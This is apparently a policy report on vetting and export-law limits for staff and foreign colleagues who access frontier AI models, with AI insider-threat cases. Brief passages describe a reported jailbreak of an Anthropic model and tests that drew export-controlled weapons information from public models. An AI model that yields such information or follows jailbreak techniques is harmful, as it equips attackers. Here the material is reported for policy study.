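In Britain, time spent in the country matters more than citizenship at the lower levels of vetting. The residence thresholds that AISI gives exist because vetting officers need records to search. A department may accept shorter residence if it can get reliable information from abroad, which probably favours applicants from countries whose police cooperate with Britain's.

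Some British jobs are closed to foreigners, however long they have lived in the UK. Civil service rules allow departments to reserve posts for UK nationals if the work requires special allegiance to the state. MI5, MI6 and GCHQ recruit only British citizens, although dual nationals can apply.

### Nuclear work: fitness as well as loyalty

American nuclear employers have their own clearances, Q and L, under the Atomic Energy Act. Q requires roughly the same investigation as Top Secret and can give access to the most sensitive nuclear weapons information and material. L is closer to Secret and gives more limited access. Officials decide who gets either clearance using the same thirteen guidelines, which are set out in SEAD-4. When SEAD-4 appeared in 2017, the Energy Department said in a rule on govinfo that it had to adopt them.

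The Atomic Energy Act also treats information about the design of nuclear weapons, known as Restricted Data, as classified from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out without government help. Other information in the United States is usually classified only when an official decides it should be. In principle, Restricted Data could include text written by an AI model, so a nuclear evaluation may need cleared staff even when the company's model is not itself classified.

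The most dangerous jobs, such as working on a nuclear explosive or handling enough plutonium to make one, require certification under the Human Reliability Program (HRP) as well as a Q clearance. The clearance process mostly assesses whether a person will keep secrets, and the HRP adds an assessment of whether they are currently fit to do the job safely.

Certification lasts a year at a time. Each year a supervisor reviews the person's conduct, and a doctor does a medical assessment that includes a psychological evaluation. Officials review the security file, and the person takes unannounced drug and alcohol tests. Counterintelligence staff may also evaluate them. Staff must report conditions that need treatment or medication, and a manager who has doubts about someone can take them off the work immediately.

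A technician might be temporarily taken off duty because a new medicine makes her drowsy, or because she is not coping after a death in the family. Neither suggests disloyalty, and a search of criminal and financial records might miss both. The programme could be useful for AI evaluators because many insider problems involve mistakes or distress. But it is expensive and intrusive, and would be hard to justify for someone who sends prompts to a model through an API. People who could take a model's weights, or who know how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous, are more comparable to the staff it covers.

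### What intelligence and defence work add

Intelligence employers also use polygraphs and compartmented access to information. A counterintelligence polygraph covers subjects such as espionage, sabotage and unauthorised foreign contacts. The CIA and the National Security Agency use a fuller version that also covers serious crime, drugs and lies on the application form. Outside the intelligence agencies, the U.S. Code provides for a counterintelligence polygraph programme at the Energy Department.

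Under SEAD-4, officials may not take action against someone because an examiner's reading of the polygraph charts suggests deception, unless they also have other significant information. Refusing a required polygraph, however, normally ends the application. Much of the test's value to the agency probably comes from what people admit during it.

Compartments limit how much any one person can see. A Top Secret clearance makes an analyst eligible for sensitive compartmented information (the SCI in TS/SCI), but she sees only the compartments her work requires. An analyst briefed on how the United States collects information about Iranian missiles does not automatically get access to the Russian files. She signs an agreement before she enters a compartment and loses access when she leaves the project. RAND notes that some agencies add their own requirements to those in SEAD-4.

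Defence work involves private companies, so the government vets the employer as well as the employee. A contractor needs a facility clearance before its staff can access classified material, and a government agency or another cleared contractor has to sponsor the contractor for it. The contractor's key managers need clearances, and it must appoint a security officer and run an insider threat programme.

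DCSA also looks at who owns the company. If foreign investors could influence how the company handles secrets, DCSA may require measures such as excluding those investors from certain decisions or placing the classified business under a separate board of American citizens. DCSA aims to vet 90% of companies and their ownership within 14 days of receiving the paperwork, and to have any protective measures in place within 45 days on average. Even if DCSA meets these targets, a small evaluator that has never done classified work would need months to prepare, then more months to clear its staff.

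### Routes for non-citizens

American rules let an agency grant a non-citizen a Limited Access Authorization for classified work when a particular project needs that person's special expertise. The authorization goes no higher than Secret, covers only that project, and excludes Restricted Data and most intelligence. Investigators must be able to check the past ten years of the person's life.

The holder may see only information that the United States could release to the holder's government. A British cryptographer could plausibly qualify, but a Chinese one almost certainly couldn't, however good her record, because the United States would release hardly any classified information to China.

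Allies can avoid much of this by recognising each other's vetting. If a Dutch official needs to see classified material in Washington, the Dutch government vets her and confirms her clearance to the Americans. The Americans can then show her material that they have agreed to release to the Netherlands, provided she needs it for her work. Her clearance doesn't entitle her to see everything that an American with the same clearance could.

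Recognising another country's clearance saves time, but the host then relies on that country's judgement, as the United States did when the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs came to Los Alamos with British approval. Recognition also depends on agreements between governments to protect classified information. The Dutch government has no general duty to vouch for a virologist whom METR wants to hire.

Far more foreigners do unclassified research, which requires no clearance, at the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. In a U.S. Senate letter of June 2026, Tom Cotton and Mike Lee gave the department's figures for Chinese nationals in fiscal year 2025: about 2,100 employees, 1,300 people on long research assignments and 1,900 short-term visits. The figures cover people who had permission to be there, and the letter gives no count of thefts, although the senators wrote of Chinese nationals "infiltrating"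 the laboratories.

Department of Energy laboratories manage foreign nationals' access to unclassified work under the department's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program*, an order dated 31 March 2026. How much scrutiny people get depends on where they come from and what they will work on. Since late 2025, people from countries on the department's sensitive list have needed approval before they start at Berkeley Lab, which does unclassified science. Staff from a narrower group of "countries of risk" may not host visitors from countries on the sensitive list.

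Other laboratories apply the rules with some flexibility. Jefferson Lab (2025), a particle accelerator centre in Virginia, told staff that the required background check would remain valid for two years. It can let some outside scientists in to use its equipment before their checks are complete.

Work on some subjects can require a review of any non-citizen. Berkeley Lab reviews foreigners before they start work on certain unclassified subjects, including export-controlled technology and information about vulnerabilities in computer systems. AI cyber evaluations can produce information very similar to the latter. The review is a useful precedent for evaluators because it protects hazardous information without classifying it or closing the rest of the laboratory to foreigners.

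Nationality can still override everything else. Citizens of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism need approval from an under secretary of energy to enter Berkeley Lab, even briefly. The lab says this applies to green card holders but not to people who have become American citizens.

The three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, are stricter. Under the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*, citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea may not enter non-public areas that directly support the nuclear weapons agency's work. The ban also covers weapons production plants and certain sites that support naval nuclear propulsion. It took effect on 15 April 2025, and a December 2025 law moved it to a different part of the U.S. Code.

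The energy secretary can waive the bar for an individual, but must certify to Congress at least 30 days before the visit that it serves national security and that the visitor will see no classified information or Restricted Data. The secretary must also certify that other relevant agencies were consulted on how to reduce the risk, and that the background check found no previously unreported links to the military or intelligence services of any of the four countries.

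The law exempts permanent residents and people involved in international nuclear inspections or in some exchanges on preventing the spread of weapons. It also allows areas to be treated separately in buildings used for both weapons work and basic science. One example is the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore, where officials may decide which areas the bar covers (Ambrose, 2024, *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*).

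Congress considered extending the bar to all 17 laboratories in 2024 but rejected the idea. The Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) describes a bill that would revive it, add Cuba to the list and withdraw access that people already have. The energy secretary could still grant waivers, but would have to report each one to Congress within 30 days. The bill would extend a rule designed for weapons sites to laboratories where many Chinese researchers now work.

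### What a private AI employer lacks

The regimes differ in what they protect, and in whether a foreigner needs a passport, a period of residence or a waiver:

| Regime | What it protects | Who is eligible | Depth of checks | Treatment of foreigners | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defence contractor | Secret and Top Secret material | US citizens with a sponsor | Records; interviews for Top Secret; continuous vetting | Limited Access Authorization, up to Secret | 197 days for Secret, 243 for Top Secret |
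| US nuclear weapons work | Restricted Data, weapons and nuclear material | US citizens with Q or L | Clearance checks; yearly medical and conduct reviews in HRP posts | Unclassified areas only; bar on four nationalities, with waiver | No separate figure for Q or L; HRP renewed yearly; Congress wants background checks on visitors from sensitive countries done within 15 days |
| US intelligence | Intelligence sources and methods | US citizens, with rare exceptions | Top Secret checks, often a polygraph; access by compartment | Mostly through allied governments | Top Secret process plus any polygraph |
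| US unclassified national laboratory | Export-controlled and other sensitive research | Most nationalities | Depends on country and subject | Prior approval for some countries and subjects | No official figure known |
| UK, CTC or SC | Sensitive sites; Secret material at SC | No general citizenship rule | Police and MI5 records; credit check for SC | Usually 2+ years' residence | Residence period, then processing |
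| UK, DV | Top Secret material | Mostly UK nationals in practice | SC checks, financial review and long interview | Usually 10+ years' residence; some posts reserved | Residence period, then processing |

An AI developer or private evaluator could copy parts of these regimes without government help. It could rate each job by the harm its holder could do, limit each project to named people and ask supervisors to review those people regularly. Just Security argues for private vetting based on individual risk. Other features depend on classified information or state powers.

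Security clearances are for people who need access to classified information. An unreleased model is usually a trade secret rather than classified information, so a company can't have its staff cleared merely because the model is dangerous. Some employees may have clearances because the company also does classified work for the government, but those clearances don't determine who should have access to the company's own models.

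Access to police and intelligence files is another difficulty. A private background-check firm can search public court records and, with the applicant's consent, obtain a credit report, but it can't search MI5's files or find out whether American intelligence has seen the applicant meeting a foreign agent. Even the Energy Department relies on information from the FBI and the Director of National Intelligence when it checks visitors to the weapons laboratories. An AI company might discover an applicant's undisclosed consulting job, but is much less likely to discover that a foreign intelligence service recruited him.

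Private employers also have less power to make people submit to checks. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most of them from using polygraphs but exempts the government. Disability law restricts when they can require medical or psychological examinations, so a company could not simply introduce a version of the HRP for all its staff. Lying to a company's security team can get someone fired, but unlike lying on an SF-86, it isn't normally a federal crime.

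The government is also freer to turn people away. It can refuse a clearance over an unresolved doubt, with little risk that a court will overrule it. A company that rejected the engineer because her parents live in Shanghai could face a claim of national-origin discrimination.

Congress has given private employers some of these powers before. Companies that run American nuclear power stations must send workers' fingerprints for an FBI criminal history check before the workers can enter protected areas unescorted. They must also assess workers psychologically and train staff to report worrying behaviour in colleagues. The rules don't require citizenship, though the company must verify a foreigner's immigration status. No comparable law seems to exist for AI developers or the outside organisations that test their models.

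## When may a foreign colleague use a frontier model under US law?

A foreign colleague in the United States can usually use a frontier model (one of the most capable available) without government permission. The exceptions come from export law, which covers information as well as goods and can apply within a single office. It also applies to AI companies that do no classified work. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used it to cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, including for those who worked at the company.

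### What counts as a deemed export

Under two sets of US regulations, giving controlled information to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover commercial goods and know-how that could also have military uses, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items, and the State Department is responsible for them.

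The term "foreign person" covers fewer people than "foreign national". According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the rules apply to every non-citizen except green card holders and protected people such as refugees and asylees. Students, tourists and engineers on work visas are foreign persons. The Shanghai-born engineer whose parents could cost her a security clearance would have stopped being a foreign person when she got her green card, years before she became a citizen.

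The answer also depends on what the colleague receives. Under BIS regulations, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals controlled technology or source code, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. A conversation at a whiteboard can therefore be a release. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Handing over a password can also require a licence if the person sharing it knows that it will lead to an unlicensed release.

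*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of an American in a Manhattan office who shares AI prompts with a Canadian colleague. If the prompts include controlled biological information, the American has exported that information to Canada.

Published information is exempt from the EAR, and so are the results of fundamental research intended for publication. These exemptions cover most of the open evaluation work that AISI and others do. But once an organisation decides to keep a result confidential, the fundamental research exemption no longer applies. An evaluator who withholds a dangerous laboratory protocol for safety reasons may therefore need a licence to show it to a foreign colleague, but would not need one if a journal had published it.

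### When a model's answer is controlled

Export controls depend on what the information is, not on whether an engineer or an AI model wrote it. The EAR cover proprietary information about how to produce Nipah virus, the 1918 pandemic influenza strain or the toxin ricin. A biological evaluation may test whether a model can supply that information. If the model can, whoever reads the answer has received controlled technology.

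One evaluation can involve several exports. A Canadian tester might need controlled details to write a good prompt, then see more in the model's answer. A British colleague might read about both sets of details in the report, and another foreign colleague might need the transcript to improve the model's safeguards. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the EAR's definition of technology arguably covers outputs from cyber tests that help someone develop or use tools for cyberattacks.

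Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a model's answers should not count as public merely because models learn mostly from public text. It gives two main reasons: a model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and an answer to one user is not a publication. The first reason matters more to evaluators because they are looking for new combinations. An answer that merely repeats a textbook should still be exempt, but it can take an expert hours to confirm that an answer does only that.

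The Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work, asked public models from four leading American developers about several categories of military equipment and had an expert in arms export rules judge the answers. Every model produced information that the ITAR would probably control in at least one category. The institute asked plain questions and did not try to get around safeguards, so a tester using a model without safeguards would probably see more of it. However, the institute did not build anything to check that the answers were correct, and the State Department makes the final decision on what is controlled.

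A team of only citizens doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because the EAR also prohibit Americans from knowingly providing services that "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons anywhere in the world. Bloomfield and his co-authors think honest safety testing should not count, but they wanted BIS to say so, because a researcher who gets a model to describe a weapon might reasonably worry about prison.

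### Licences under the commercial and arms rules

Many foreign colleagues need no licence under the EAR. Nationals of countries in the Australia Group, whose 43 members coordinate controls on chemical and biological exports, can receive certain biological technologies without one. India joined the group in 2018, so the Indian virologist who could not work at CAISI might be able to read much of the same material at a private evaluator.

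A Chinese colleague would usually need a licence to access controlled biological technology. According to Just Security, each application covers one person and includes a CV, which officials use to assess the risk that the information will end up elsewhere. The employer must keep the person away from the controlled work until the government decides. Approval can come with conditions, such as a technology control plan, which is the employer's written procedure for who may see what.

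The ITAR are much less flexible and require State Department authorisation for nearly every transfer of controlled technical data to a foreign person. Canada, Britain and Australia have some exemptions, but these exclude controlled information about biological agents, so even a British anthrax specialist would need permission to discuss how to turn the bacterium into a weapon.

Nationals of some countries are very unlikely to get permission. The ITAR text that FindLaw reproduces lists eight countries under a "policy of denial": Belarus, Burma, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela. Because refusal is the default, a good record and a trustworthy employer are unlikely to help a Chinese applicant.

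The two regimes also define nationality differently. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the EAR count only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the ITAR count every citizenship the person has ever held. Someone who was born Chinese and later became Canadian is therefore Canadian under the EAR, but under the ITAR a release to her is also an export to China.

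| | Commercial rules (EAR) | Arms rules (ITAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Commerce Department | State Department |
| Biological example | How to produce ricin or Nipah virus | How to turn anthrax into a weapon |
| Nationality that counts | Most recent citizenship or permanent residency | Every citizenship ever held, and any current permanent residency |
| Colleague from an allied country | Often no licence for biological technology | Authorisation almost always needed |
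| Chinese colleague | Licence possible, case by case | Policy of denial |
| Green card holder or US citizen | Not a foreign person | Not a foreign person |

An employer can't always tell in advance which rules will apply. A question about growing a pathogen may produce an answer about dispersing it, which moves the conversation from the EAR towards the ITAR. Just Security therefore accepts that companies may have to exclude Chinese nationals from tests meant to elicit information about weapons, even though it opposes a general ban on foreign staff.

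Timing makes licences hard to use. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel estimate that an initial authorisation takes a month or more, while evaluators may have only days with a model before its release. Both agencies can issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated disclosures to named people, which are more practical for a permanent evaluation team. The employer has to apply for one before it knows which model it will test or what the model will be able to do.

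In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for general authorisations that would let companies run CBRN tests without individual licences. Bloomfield and his co-authors proposed a narrower exemption for approved organisations that screen their staff and keep records for the government to audit. They suggested it might cover only people from low-risk countries. Such an exemption would speed up work with Canadian and British specialists, but might do nothing for the Chinese researchers who make up so much of the American AI workforce.

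### The directive of 12 June 2026

Until June 2026, US export rules mainly covered particular pieces of information. A foreign employee could use a frontier model freely, and export law might apply only if the model produced controlled information. The Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic applied to the models themselves.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, shortly after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable was the public version, and that Mythos had some safeguards lifted and went to a smaller group of users.

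The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere. It threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. The restriction applied to Canadians in Toronto, Indian customers in California and Anthropic's foreign staff. Under the usual definition of "foreign person", employees with green cards were unaffected.

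The order restricted access by nationality. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it turned off both models for everyone, including American customers. Its other models stayed available.

The letter gave no specific reason. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) includes an explanation from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that could give users the equivalent of a working cyber weapon. News reports identified the partner as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. According to Sacks, the administration imposed the export control as a last resort after Anthropic refused its request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Fox Business,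 *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. It described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any faults it found. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. The government had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It also argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer.

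In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." S&P Global (2026) reports that he pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the letter, because letters of this kind don't require formal review.

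The two sides may have been describing different things. It is hard to tell from a few known bugs in one demonstration what else the same technique could unlock, and hard to judge Sacks's description of a cyber weapon without the government's technical evidence. Either way, the dispute was about safeguards against outside users. None of these explanations involved alleged wrongdoing by a foreign employee, yet the letter cut off Anthropic's foreign staff along with everyone else.

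The government reversed the measure in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained restricted, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5. This makes some sense if the government's real concern was how widely Anthropic distributed Fable, not who worked on it.

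On 30 June, the department withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments and began restoring access on 1 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* notes that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed, particularly about access by foreign nationals.

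### What the directive meant for evaluation

It is unclear how much safety work stopped during those 18 days, but the letter's wording shows who needed a licence to take part. Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks. Rozenshtein warned on 15 June that a control on the models' weights could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem that worried the government. American staff and green card holders could lawfully continue, so the effect would have depended on how many of the relevant specialists were foreign persons, a figure Anthropic has not published.

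Taken literally, the letter also applied to outside evaluators. AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, but Anthropic would have needed a licence before AISI could test the model again, because the regulations count organisations set up outside the United States as foreign persons. The exemption of 26 June covered only organisations on the government's list, which Anthropic described as American bodies that operate and defend critical infrastructure. An American evaluator with foreign staff would have had to be on the list too.

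That exemption is also a precedent for trusting an employer without examining each of its staff. Lutnick gave the foreign employees of approved organisations blanket permission to use Mythos 5. This is fast, and it avoids treating a Canadian and an Iranian differently because of their passports, but it leaves the employer to judge individuals.

### Was access an export at all?

The directive's use of the words "export" and "release" is a weak point, because a person who prompts a model through an API never receives its weights or source code. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated similar cloud services as outside export law, and those opinions were still on the BIS website when the letter went out.

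Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers that the government could reply that access to a model might be a release because it can allow copying. Users can sometimes copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. The essay counters that engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the regulations expressly exclude finished programs from deemed exports.

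A narrower theory is that individual answers are exports when they contain controlled technology. The regulations support this theory more firmly, but it would more easily justify restricting particular tests or topics than banning use of the whole model. An Anthropic employee who handles the weights is a different case because the weights are the technology itself, but the rules there are confused too. The Biden administration added certain model weights to the control list in January 2025. The Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, but BIS's copy of the regulations still contains part of it.

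The letter's other legal basis was a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave factual grounds for worrying about those services, but finds no precedent for using the rule to require licences for every foreigner in the world.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, which had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Now that the controls are gone, a court may never need to decide the main question. Congress could settle it instead through the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled technology. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. If it becomes law, a future letter like Lutnick's would have a much stronger legal basis.

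An employer can't plan on the assumption that the first letter was unlawful, because it would have to obey a second one immediately and contest it later. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit who gets their models. He was referring to developers that don't follow the administration's voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release. An executive order of 2 June set up that process, which lets developers give the government access up to 30 days early. The process may reduce the risk of another surprise, but it does not guarantee foreign employees access.

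Members of both parties objected to how the department acted. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the department to explain its legal authority, technical evaluations and review process (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

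### Washington's offer to help with vetting

About a week before the directive, President Trump had signed a memorandum that took a different approach. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) instructed the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing threat intelligence and holding joint security exercises.

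This could give private employers the benefit of intelligence they can't gather themselves. A company may find an applicant's undisclosed second job, but only the government is likely to know that he has met a foreign intelligence officer. Just Security suggests that agencies keep the underlying intelligence and send the company only a recommendation about access. That would protect sources and might avoid some of the difficulties that state employment law creates for private checks. But an employee might lose access because of an allegation that neither he nor his employer can see. Someone refused a security clearance at least gets written reasons and a right to appeal.

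The offer is also quite limited as written. The memorandum gave the agencies 120 days, until early October 2026, to develop the partnerships, but it doesn't require them to include vetting or publish the terms. It is unclear whether any partnership yet provides vetting. The memorandum refers to private-sector companies and the security of their technology, so a small non-profit evaluator might not qualify, even if its staff use the same unreleased models as the developer's staff.

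Republican Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards*, they asked how each company currently detects Chinese espionage, manages insider threats from China, secures sensitive information about its models and alerts the government to security threats.

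Detailed answers would be valuable because so little is public about how AI developers vet staff. It is unclear how much the nine companies have disclosed in response. The list also leaves out the outside evaluators, so a senator who wanted to know who can use a model with its safeguards removed would need to ask METR, SecureBio and Irregular as well.

### Who wants foreign staff barred, and who doesn't

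Some officials have wanted to go further than a temporary directive. According to Just Security, the technology news outlet The Information reported that members of the administration had floated barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models. Industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order. The officials are unnamed, so it is hard to know how much support they had or whether they would have exempted citizens of allied countries.

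The case for a bar is that China has a long record of espionage against American companies, a single dishonest employee could do lasting damage, and a company can apply a rule about immigration status on an employee's first day without access to secret files. But a bar based on export law would exclude a British biosecurity expert on a work visa and admit a Chinese citizen with a green card. A bar on all non-citizens would exclude both, though it would still admit naturalised citizens with the same kinds of family ties abroad.

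Grassley and Banks share the concern about China, but their questions, as the committee describes them, are about safeguards and don't propose a ban. Not every politician who worries about espionage supports citizens-only rules.

Others regard foreign researchers mainly as a national asset. Rozenshtein argues that lasting controls on foreign employees' access to weights would make it very hard for American companies to recruit the people their lead depends on. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel argue that a company that limits its tests to Americans may miss a dangerous capability, because many leading biosecurity experts are Canadian, British or European.

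Just Security agrees that foreign talent is an asset, but recommends that companies vet individuals according to the harm they could do. It cites a precedent in ITAR, the US arms export rules. One exemption allows certain transfers to employees of other nationalities if their employer screens them for "substantive contacts" with countries of concern, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with a government's agents. The exemption is for foreign organisations that already have US approval to receive the material, so an AI company in California could copy the screening method but would still need its own authorisation.

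The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Even Just Security would keep Chinese nationals away from some CBRN tests, because the arms rules leave little choice, and even the June directive ended with Anthropic's foreign staff back at work. The unresolved dispute is about the much larger body of work in between, such as testing an unreleased model's coding skills or checking whether its filters can be bypassed. For that work, a blanket bar based on nationality makes sense only if nationality reliably predicts who will betray an employer, or if employers have no better way to find out.

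## How large is the insider risk, and does nationality predict it?

Criminal cases involving insiders at AI developers are too few to calculate a rate, and none of those described here involved an outside evaluator or the theft of a frontier model's weights. Larger counts of espionage in the United States suggest that foreign-born people appear among known spies more often than their numbers would predict, though how much more often depends heavily on the comparison group. Those counts still allow a rough estimate of how much safety a citizens-only rule would add.

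### Linwei Ding and Google

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, as a software engineer in May 2019. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said he began stealing three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him. He took details of the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models, including chip designs.

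Ding copied more than 2,000 pages to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that the government said 105 of the documents were trade secrets. News reports call Ding a Chinese national, which doesn't establish whether he had a green card and so whether he was a "foreign person" under the export rules.

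Google's monitoring missed the main theft while it was happening. According to the indictment, Ding pasted material into a notes program on his laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. In late December 2023, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own AI company. It then searched his network history and found the uploads, which had begun about 19 months earlier.

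In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions and upheld the rest. Both sets of charges concerned the same documents. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that espionage also required proof that he intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

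Prosecutors had some evidence of this. In late 2023 Ding applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's government and wrote that he planned to help China achieve internationally competitive computing power. But most of the copying had happened months earlier. Courthouse News reported that, at a hearing before the ruling, Chhabria called it "too great a leap" to infer Ding's intentions in the spring from his dealings with Chinese state bodies in November. The judge also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

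Ding got one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and an order to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026). He is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company and four entities linked to one of its backers, under a law that covers significant trade-secret theft whether or not a state was behind it.

Ding is a convicted thief, although some coverage of the sanctions still describes him as a convicted spy. His case is good evidence that an engineer with business prospects in China may steal to pursue them, but much weaker evidence that Beijing directs staff inside American AI companies.

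### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that the company dated the recorder's installation to about 28 September and found its contents encrypted. Office cameras had recorded Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer since July 2025, near the room on several earlier dates. He was not authorized to attend meetings there.

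The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has not been convicted. People used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, so the recorder could have captured valuable information without anyone accessing a computer. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026).

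State involvement is disputed. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan to an AI venture in Saudi Arabia, and that he replied he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. They also say a Saudi military official paid for his wife and son to fly out after the arrest. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his entire bail.

These contacts could also fit an ordinary job offer and a government helping a citizen in trouble. The defence says the couple planned to spend his parental leave in Saudi Arabia and had bought one-way tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation. Prosecutors have not said what he wanted the recordings for.

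Judge Alex Tse first kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk, then on 24 November approved his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or worked for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that nobody should assume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting.

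Alfozan was almost certainly not a foreign person under the export rules. His lawyers say he has been a permanent resident since 2020 (ABC News, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*, 2026). *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) also states that he had a green card. If the June directive against Anthropic had covered OpenAI instead, it would not have affected his access.

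A citizens-only rule would have excluded him, though he might soon have become a citizen. He had lived in the United States for 15 years, studied at MIT and Berkeley, and had a citizenship interview due in November 2026. In April, Katrina Mulligan, an OpenAI national security official, had called for a faster route to citizenship for workers like him. Under such a policy, he might already have been a citizen when he joined the company.

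### Citizens and domestic rivals

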